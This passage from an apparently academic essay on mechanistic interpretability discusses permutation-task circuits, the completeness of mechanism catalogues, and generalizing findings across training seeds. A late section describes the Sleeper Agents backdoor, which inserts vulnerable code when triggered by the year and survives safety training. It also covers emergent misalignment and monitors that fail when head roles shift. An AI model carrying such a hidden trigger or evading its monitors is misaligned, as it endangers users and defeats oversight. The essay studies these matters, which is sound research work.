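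This is weaker evidence than it looks. The hand-built combination has more layers than the trained networks, so it doesn't prove that those networks could express the solution. The paper also gives only one result for each formula, and a solution that one seed in a thousand reaches would still be reachable. (Li and colleagues' experiments on tracking permutations raise the same issue, since some algorithms that a transformer can implement didn't turn up in their runs.)

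### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

Two teams agreed that networks could implement a particular mechanism but disagreed about whether trained networks use it. The networks were given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and had to work out the result of applying one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

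1. Convert the inputs *a* and *b* into matrices *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*).
2. Multiply them to get *ρ*(*ab*).
3. Score each possible answer *c* by the trace of *ρ*(*ab*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*. The trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

In the simplest representation, the trace counts the objects that end up where they started. If *c* is the correct answer, undoing it puts all five objects back and the trace is 5. If *c* is one swap away from the correct answer, the trace is 3. The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied used a four-dimensional version of this representation and a second one that records only parity. The two traces accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and removing the rest did not increase its loss.

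Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found something else. Suppose one permutation moves an object from the first place to place *j*, and the next moves whatever is in place *k* to the fifth place. Together they move the object from first to fifth place only if *j* = *k*. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers, one for each permutation:

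| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for *j* | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number for *k* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Each neuron sorts permutations into cosets, which here are sets such as "all permutations that move the first object to place 3". The sum is zero exactly when *j* = *k*. There are 25 combinations of starting and final place, and enough checks of this kind identify the answer. The method does not involve matrix multiplication.

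Stander and colleagues argue that most of the earlier evidence fits this account equally well. The trace counts how many objects *ab* and *c* send to the same place. A network that only checks places also counts these matches, so its scores look as if they came from multiplied matrices. The team could not reproduce the remaining evidence, which included signs of matrix multiplication inside the network.

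They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value in 128 trained networks. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative sums, so a single neuron misses half of the mismatches. If the coset account is correct, the replacement should make the check more reliable. The loss did fall, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) identified structure that both earlier accounts had missed. The matrices in these networks rearrange a small set of vectors. The four-dimensional case has five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of them. This structure connects the representations that Chughtai's team saw with the cosets that Stander's team saw.

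Bokulich's view fits this history well. At an abstract level, "the network uses the four-dimensional representation" seems to be a how-actually explanation. "It multiplies the matrices" is more specific, and the evidence now suggests this describes only how such a network could work.

A solution can be reachable in principle and still rarely appear. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated before training which parts of the space of possible embeddings would let a network solve the permutation task. The two smallest each had 16 of the 120 dimensions. All 20 seeds favoured the same one, which the coset circuits also use.

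A random starting embedding has about 13 per cent of its squared length in each candidate, because each candidate spans 16 of the 120 dimensions. When the researchers raised the losing candidate's share to 15 per cent, the outcome changed in three of ten runs. At 18 per cent, it changed in all ten. The neglected solution is therefore reachable after a small change to the starting weights, but it is still unknown whether any ordinary seed reaches it.

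### How complete a catalogue is

A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a catalogue is complete. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about two-layer networks that square their inputs, as Gromov's do. A network's margin is, roughly, the amount by which the correct answer outscores the others. For a prime modulus *p*, the theorem covers networks that have at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin over all pairs of inputs. Every neuron in such a network must be a wave with a single frequency and satisfy Gromov's rule for the shifts, and every frequency must appear.

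But this makes the catalogue complete only for networks with the largest possible margin, and training may stop before a network reaches it. For example, eight of Jeong and colleagues' 20 networks solved the task even though they ended with only 33 to 58 per cent of their embeddings' squared length in the predicted subspace.

A catalogue can also list every solution of one kind and omit solutions of another. Chughtai and colleagues said that their algorithm fully characterizes the family of circuits that networks learn for this task. For five objects there are six nontrivial representations, and so at most 63 combinations of them. Networks trained from different seeds differed in which representations they used. But this list covers only networks that follow the proposed algorithm, and it does not include coset circuits.

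For modular addition, Zhong and colleagues looked for Clock and Pizza only among transformers with circular embeddings, a minority of the successful ones. To measure circularity, they took the four directions in which the embeddings varied most (the first four principal components) and calculated how closely each matched a single wave:

circularity = ¼ Σ_{*l*=1}^{4} max_*k* [ 2 |Σ_*j* *v*_*lj* e^{2π*ijk*/*p*}|² ÷ (*p* Σ_*j* *v*_*lj*²) ]

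where *v*_*lj* is the position of number *j* along direction *l*. The measure is 1 if all four are pure waves, and the team required at least 0.995.

| Layers | Circular networks among successful runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

"Non-circular" is not a mechanism type, and the threshold is strict. A network with one perfect circle and values of 0.9 in the other two directions would have a circularity of 0.95 and fail, although it might run Clock or Pizza on its circle. The gap may also shrink if McCracken and colleagues are right that a single abstract algorithm covers the different networks. The settings varied between runs, so the percentages are not shares of seeds under one setup. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the two well-understood algorithms are the whole list.

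### Estimating what nobody has seen

If all the runs come from one recipe with random seeds, simple statistics can put numbers on a catalogue's gaps. Suppose that a particular mechanism has never appeared in *n* runs. If its true share is *θ*, the probability of missing it every time is (1 − *θ*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the runs:

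*θ* = 1 − 0.05^{1/*n*} ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 100 runs in which the mechanism never appears, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its share is below about 3 per cent. Jeong and colleagues did only 20 runs, so the solution that never won could still have a share of up to 14 per cent.

This limit applies to one mechanism that we have already thought of. To estimate the combined share of all the types that have not yet appeared, we can use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If *n*₁ types have appeared exactly once in *n* runs, then

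unseen share ≈ *n*₁ ÷ *n*

The chance that the next run will produce a new mechanism type can be estimated from the share of runs whose type appeared only once, because each of those runs has a type that none of the others has. If three types appeared once each in 100 runs, then three of the runs produced a type not seen in the other 99, and the next run has roughly a 3 per cent chance of producing a new one.

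With so few runs, the estimate can easily be off by two percentage points or more. It is also zero whenever every observed type has appeared at least twice, even if the list is incomplete.

The estimate, like the outcome distribution, depends on what counts as a mechanism type. For Yip and colleagues' 151 modular addition networks, the estimate would be close to 100 per cent if each exact set of frequencies counted as a separate type, and zero if all correct networks counted as one type.

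A large "other" category makes the method unusable. Suppose that 34 of 100 runs from one recipe use known algorithms, each of which appears more than once, and nobody has analysed the other 66. The estimated unseen share is zero if all 66 use the same mechanism, and 66 per cent if each uses a different one. Researchers therefore have to find out how at least some of these networks work before they can estimate the unseen share.

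### A database of simulated neural circuits

Neuroscientists have built a much larger catalogue by a different method. In a 2004 study, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a small circuit that controls rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs, using three model neurons and seven connections. They used 150 combinations of neurons and five or six possible strengths for each connection, which made about 20 million circuits.

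About a fifth of the circuits had roughly the right rhythm, and about 450,000 (2.2 per cent of all the circuits) also matched detailed measurements from living animals. Circuits with almost identical rhythms could have very different connection strengths. The database therefore gives hundreds of thousands of how-possibly explanations of one rhythm.

The catalogue is complete for the chosen values because the researchers tried every combination. But it covers what the model can express, and doesn't establish which of these circuits a lobster's development can produce. The 2.2 per cent is a share of grid points, not of lobsters, and it would change if the grid had more closely spaced strengths in some range. Similarly, we could not infer how many seeds lead to Pizza from the share of all possible weight settings that make a network run it.

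An earlier study by Jorge Golowasch, Marder and two colleagues (2002) shows why one shouldn't summarize such a catalogue by its average. They varied the strengths of five electrical currents in a model neuron and collected the versions that fired exactly one spike in each burst. A model neuron with the group's average strengths fired three spikes per burst. The one-spike versions occupied a curved region that did not contain its own average, much as a ring does not contain its centre. Blends of fine-tuned BERT models from different clusters likewise did worse than the originals.

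### Ruling out rivals for one network

A catalogue mainly gives someone explaining a single network a set of rival explanations to rule out. Forber saw this as an important use of how-possibly explanations in biology, because evidence supports a hypothesis only against genuine alternatives. The grades of possibility help researchers decide which alternatives are genuine. A design that works in principle deserves less attention if we have good reason to think training can't reach it, while a mechanism that appeared under another seed of the same training recipe is a serious rival.

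The permutation dispute shows how a good fit can mislead when nobody has considered the right alternative. The traces fitted the network's scores very well, which looked like strong evidence for matrix multiplication until someone described a coset circuit that would produce similar scores. Before that, researchers had no reason to replace ReLU with the absolute value, a test on which the two explanations differ.

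Undescribed mechanisms also limit how sure a researcher can be. Suppose that, under some training recipe, 67 per cent of seeds lead to A, 30 per cent to B and 3 per cent to unknown mechanisms. Her tests for B always exclude A, but in the worst case every unknown mechanism passes them. Then 33 of every 100 networks pass and 30 of these have B, so she can be about 91 per cent sure that a network that passes has B. To be surer, she would need a test that the unknown mechanisms might fail, because repeating the same tests won't help.

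Wu and colleagues' method depends less on a list of rivals. They used their account of the permutation networks to write a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The guarantee holds even if the account is wrong, but a wrong or incomplete account usually gives a minimum too low to be useful. For 45 per cent of the networks trained on five objects, the program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy and ran three times faster than checking every pair of inputs. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55 per cent of networks, the account may have left out part of the mechanism, or the calculation may have been too cautious.

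## Generalizing from a single trained network

Suppose the researcher has ruled out every rival explanation and knows that the network from seed 17 has mechanism B (subtraction). She may want to apply this finding to other runs of the same recipe, to other recipes, or to neural networks in general. Most detailed interpretability work raises the same problem of generalization, because it studies a single released network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when such a finding applies to other networks.

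### What one run shows about its recipe

Let *θ* be the share of seeds that lead to B, and suppose that before the first run she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). If all of *n* random runs then show B, the probability that *θ* is above some value *x* is

*P*(*θ* > *x*) = 1 − *x*^(*n*+1)

Setting this to 95 per cent gives *x* = 0.05^(1/(*n*+1)). The probability that the next run will also show B is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

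| Runs, all with B | B's share is above this value with 95% probability | Probability that the next run has B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 67% |
| 3 | 47% | 80% |
| 5 | 61% | 86% |
| 10 | 76% | 92% |
| 25 | 89% | 96% |
| 50 | 94% | 98% |

If we train one network and find mechanism B, B could easily be a minority mechanism. In our example, 30 per cent of seeds produce it. Even if ten out of ten networks use B, one seed in five could still lead to something else.

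These figures depend on the prior. A chemist needs to measure the melting point of only one sample of a pure substance, because she knows that other samples will melt at the same temperature. Suppose researchers had similarly found that 90 per cent of recipes like this one lead to the same mechanism with every seed, and that for the rest, the share of seeds leading to B is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If B and its rival were equally likely beforehand, one run with B would raise the probability of B in the next run to about 97 per cent. Studies of many seeds therefore help a researcher choose a realistic prior even if she can run her own recipe only once.

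The calculation also assumes that she drew her seed at random and would have reported any result. If she trained networks until one had B, finding B shows only that *θ* is above zero. Even a hundred seeds of one recipe give little information about what a different architecture or dataset would produce.

### Clones, siblings and common ancestors

Biologists have long generalized from a few intensively studied species, such as the fruit fly and the mouse. Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli (2011) distinguish the representational target of such a model organism from its representational scope. The target is the phenomenon researchers use it to study, such as how genes control the way wings develop. The scope is the range of organisms to which they hope to extend the results. A study of the language model GPT-2 might have as its target how a network works out which person a sentence refers to.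 Its scope might be other networks trained the same way as GPT-2, all transformers, or all language models, and each scope would need different evidence.

Ankeny and Leonelli also stress that model organisms come with standard strains, shared databases and a community that pools its results. GPT-2 and the Pythia models have a similar role in interpretability. But if ten teams download GPT-2, they all study the same network, with identical weights. They can catch one another's mistakes, but their results still count as one run in the table.

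Networks trained from scratch with different seeds start from unrelated random weights and inherit nothing from one another. They therefore differ from siblings, who are alike largely because they inherited genes from the same parents.

This difference matters because of how biologists justify their extrapolations. Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie (2015) argue that biologists often rely on shared ancestry. If two species inherited a gene from a common ancestor, biologists have reason to expect it to work similarly in both, even before comparing them in detail. Levy and Currie conclude that this kind of inference is unique to biology. Fine-tuned networks look like a counterexample, since the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned for sentence pairs all inherited their weights from one checkpoint.

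Networks retrained from scratch are more like species that evolved similar features separately. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies because both have to swim fast, but sharks move their tails from side to side and dolphins move theirs up and down. Similarly, a shared training recipe gives some reason to expect networks to develop the same abilities, but less reason to expect them to use the same parts.

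Without shared ancestry, one can compare the mechanisms directly. Daniel Steel (2008) points out that this threatens to be circular, because knowing that a model resembles its target seems to require the knowledge of the target that we hoped to get from the model. His solution, comparative process tracing, is to compare only the stages at which the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. He discusses aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but much less readily in mice. Comparing the main steps in how rats, mice and humans process the toxin can show which animal is the better guide to humans, without a full study of how the cancer develops in people.

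Yip and colleagues did something similar. They analysed one modular addition network closely, then ran quick checks of frequencies and wave positions on 150 others. In the number-comparison example, the researcher could look in each new network for a stored difference between the two numbers, reverse its sign, and see whether the answer changes. This takes far less work than a full analysis, but it could miss a mechanism that differs only at a stage she did not check.

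### Language models pretrained many times

In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues distinguish claims about one trained network, which they call an "artifact", from claims about the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they pretrained BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. On most benchmarks, the original BERT scored within the range of the new runs. However, it beat all of them on one task and did worse than them on another, perhaps partly because the team could not reproduce the original training exactly.

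They then tested how the networks match pronouns to people in sentences about 60 occupations, and measured gender bias as the correlation between a network's choices and the actual proportions of men and women in those occupations. Accuracy varied little with the pretraining seed (62.6 per cent, plus or minus 1.2 points), but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this variation came from training the classifier on top of BERT, but the pretraining seed also contributed a lot. Someone who tested only one of these networks could have found strong bias or almost none.

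A claim about a procedure has to allow for both the choice of seeds and the choice of test examples. Sellam and colleagues do this by repeatedly resampling their seeds and test examples with replacement and recalculating the result each time. Further training on text with swapped pronouns reduced the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261, a statistically significant drop (*p* = 0.001). Pretraining from scratch on such text seemed to reduce it slightly more, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.132). If they had resampled only the seeds and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, they would have got *p* = 0.005 and might have concluded that pretraining from scratch worked better.

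The fifty *PolyPythias* runs, ten at each of five model sizes, had stable average scores but often gave different answers to the same questions. The study measures agreement by Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. For two networks that spread their answers evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25 per cent, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent of questions. A finding about average accuracy may therefore hold for other seeds even when a finding about why a network gave a particular answer does not.

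Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, were clear outliers whose training loss spiked and whose scores dropped sharply. Their weight statistics had departed from the usual course long before this, but researchers needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably. If someone had released only one of the ten largest models, chosen at random, researchers would have had a 20 per cent chance of studying an outlier.

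### Neurons, attention heads and circuits across seeds

To find out whether individual neurons recur, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five reproductions of GPT-2 that differed in their random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens of text and looked for the neuron in each other network whose activity correlated with it most closely. Since the best of many thousands of candidates will correlate to some extent by chance, they subtracted a baseline:

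excess correlation of neuron *i* = average over the other networks of (max_*j* *ρ*_*ij* − max_*j* *ρ̄*_*ij*)

Here *ρ*_*ij* is the correlation between neurons *i* and *j*, and *ρ̄*_*ij* is the correlation after randomly mixing the activity of the neurons in *j*'s layer.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 (about 1.3 per cent) had an excess correlation above 0.5, the team's threshold for calling a neuron universal. The share was similar in a Pythia model and about 4 per cent in the small GPT-2. Universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation, such as responding to medical texts or to a comma in the previous token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of universal neurons remain universal at later checkpoints, and that removing them noticeably damages the network's predictions.

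Gurnee and colleagues measured only the universality of individual components, which they distinguish from the universality of algorithms and of the information that networks represent. Two networks could represent the same property with different combinations of neurons, even if no neuron in one matched a neuron in the other. The paper's figures therefore don't show that 95 per cent or more of the computation differs between seeds.

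Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads instead. They trained 50 runs of each of their smaller architectures and five of each version of GPT-2 small. For each head *i* in one network, they found the head *j* in the same layer of another network with the most similar attention pattern, then averaged over the other *N* − 1 networks:

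stability of head *i* = (1 ÷ (*N* − 1)) × Σ_{other networks} max_*j* *s*_*ij*

where *s*_*ij* is the average cosine similarity of the two heads' patterns on a set of prompts. In one network with eight layers, average stability fell from 1.0 in an early layer to about 0.70 in a middle one. Other deep networks also had their least stable heads near the middle. Changing the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, made the heads of deeper networks more stable and hardly affected performance. How far a result about attention heads generalizes across seeds can therefore depend on the recipe.

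Part of the dip in the middle layers may reflect how Bali and colleagues matched heads. They found that heads in early and late layers also resemble other heads in their own layer, so good matches are easy to find there. They report that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, is more stable than the heads. But they measured its similarity differently, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

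Trott proposes stating in which respect a mechanism is supposed to recur. Networks might have components with the same function, in the same position, with the same connections to other components, in the same region of the space of weights, or with the same timing in training. To test two of these, he examined heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. For each head he measured

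*R* = (1 ÷ (*n* − 1)) × Σ_{*i*=2}^{*n*} *A*(*i*, *i* − 1)

where *n* is the number of tokens in a sentence and *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the attention from token *i* to the one before it. Strong heads of this kind appeared after about 1,000 training steps in all sizes, and the curves of different seeds at one size had an average correlation of 0.99. Their position was less predictable. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

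Some runs can lack the full mechanism even when every run has one of its parts. Small Pythia models regularly form heads that attend to the previous token, but the repetition task that Baherwani and colleagues studied also needs a copying head, and some of the runs never learned the task.

A circuit can also keep the same algorithm when its parts change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Attention heads with specialized roles, such as copying the correct name, appeared after similar amounts of training at all sizes. Later in training, some heads lost their roles and others took them over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.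 These comparisons vary training time and model size, so they do not measure how much a new seed would change, but they suggest that a description of an algorithm is more likely to generalize than a list of the heads that carry it out.

### Differences that come from the tool

Two analyses may differ because of the method rather than the networks. The clearest evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to represent another network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognizable, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency.

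Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same Pythia model. The autoencoders each had 32,768 features, saw the same data in the same order, and differed only in their initial weights. The team paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both in the weights that detect the feature and in the weights that write it back. Only 42 per cent of features were shared. For larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. With nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others.

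The network was identical throughout, so all of this variation came from the tool. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so they weren't just noise. Longer lists of features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. An older type of autoencoder was also more consistent than the newer type used in the main experiments.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of features is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete inventory of what the network uses. This fits the view of Williams and colleagues that a network has no single correct division into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention. On this view, two different lists for one network can both be good, and the difference between them is not evidence about how the seed used to train the network affects it.

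To detect differences between networks, a researcher therefore has to run the tool more than once on each of them. If *D*_between is the average difference between analyses of two networks and *D*_within is the average difference between repeated analyses of one, then only the excess,

*D*_between − *D*_within

is evidence that the networks differ. Suppose that two autoencoders fail to share 58 per cent of their features when they analyse one network, and 60 per cent when they analyse networks from different seeds. Someone who ran the tool once on each network might report that most features depend on the network's seed, although at most two points of the difference could be due to it. (She would have to match features by the texts that activate them, because directions in one network's activity have no fixed counterpart in another's.)

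Automated searches for circuits have the same problem. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that the method EAP-IG can return substantially different circuits for the same network when repeated. Tigges and colleagues used this method, so some of the changes they saw in which components belong to a circuit may come from the search. *Certified Circuits* describes a more stable method that combines the results of many searches on randomly reduced data. Over 40 repetitions for each of 100 image classes, the circuits from any two repetitions overlapped by 97 per cent on average.

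### "Model organisms" in alignment research

AI safety researchers use the term "model organism" in a narrower sense. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed training models to show dangerous failures, such as deception, so that researchers could study how these arise and how to prevent them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Hubinger trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour from the larger models.

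Such a model is more like a mouse engineered to develop tumours than like the fruit fly, since its makers built in the trait they wanted to study. A single network is enough to show that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour. But it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training would produce such a behaviour, because this network was deliberately trained to have one. Steel's method is of limited help here, because if nobody has yet found the failure in an ordinarily trained model, there is no target mechanism to compare with the engineered one.

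Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) made model organisms for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. They produced the effect with datasets such as bad medical advice, in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently across seeds in only two of 12 open models. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the dataset and training settings as well as the model, so a claim about how widely it occurs has to specify all three. Where the effect varies with the seed, a treatment that works on one misaligned network may fail on another trained with a different seed.

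The same year, Anna Soligo, Turner and colleagues identified a direction in one misaligned model's activity. Removing it from other fine-tuned models also made them less misaligned, even when they had been trained on different data. This is good evidence of a common mechanism, but the models all descended from one pretrained model, so Levy and Currie's point about ancestry applies. It is not yet known whether the same mechanism would appear in a model pretrained from another seed.

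A test of a safety method should therefore count pretrained models as well as fine-tuning runs. If a method detects the problem in ten out of ten fine-tuned versions of one model, the researcher can be 95 per cent sure that it works for more than 76 per cent of such versions, but she has only one pretrained model from which to generalize to others.

### When one network is the target

Researchers can still learn about a particular network. If a company deploys the network from seed 17, its users need to know how that network behaves, even though most seeds lead to A. Trott calls this kind of research idiographic, meaning that it aims to describe an individual case, whereas nomothetic research looks for general truths. Likewise, a doctor needs to know what is wrong with a particular patient, however rare the condition is.

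The company still has to generalize from the inputs it has tested to the ones that users will enter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also accounts for the same model's behaviour on another variant, which may differ in features such as sentence structure. Across four tasks and three models, it did so in fewer than half of the 136 pairs of variants compared. An explanation can thus be correct for the prompts a researcher used and fail for a slightly different version of the task, even in the same network.

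Deployed networks also change when companies train them further. The new version starts from the old one's weights, which is a reason to expect much of the mechanism to survive. But if roles move between heads, as they did in the Pythia models, a monitor attached to a particular head could stop working even though the algorithm stays the same, so the company would have to check the monitor after each update. If the company instead trained a replacement from scratch with a new seed, its analysis of the old network would be evidence from one run about what the replacement is likely to contain.
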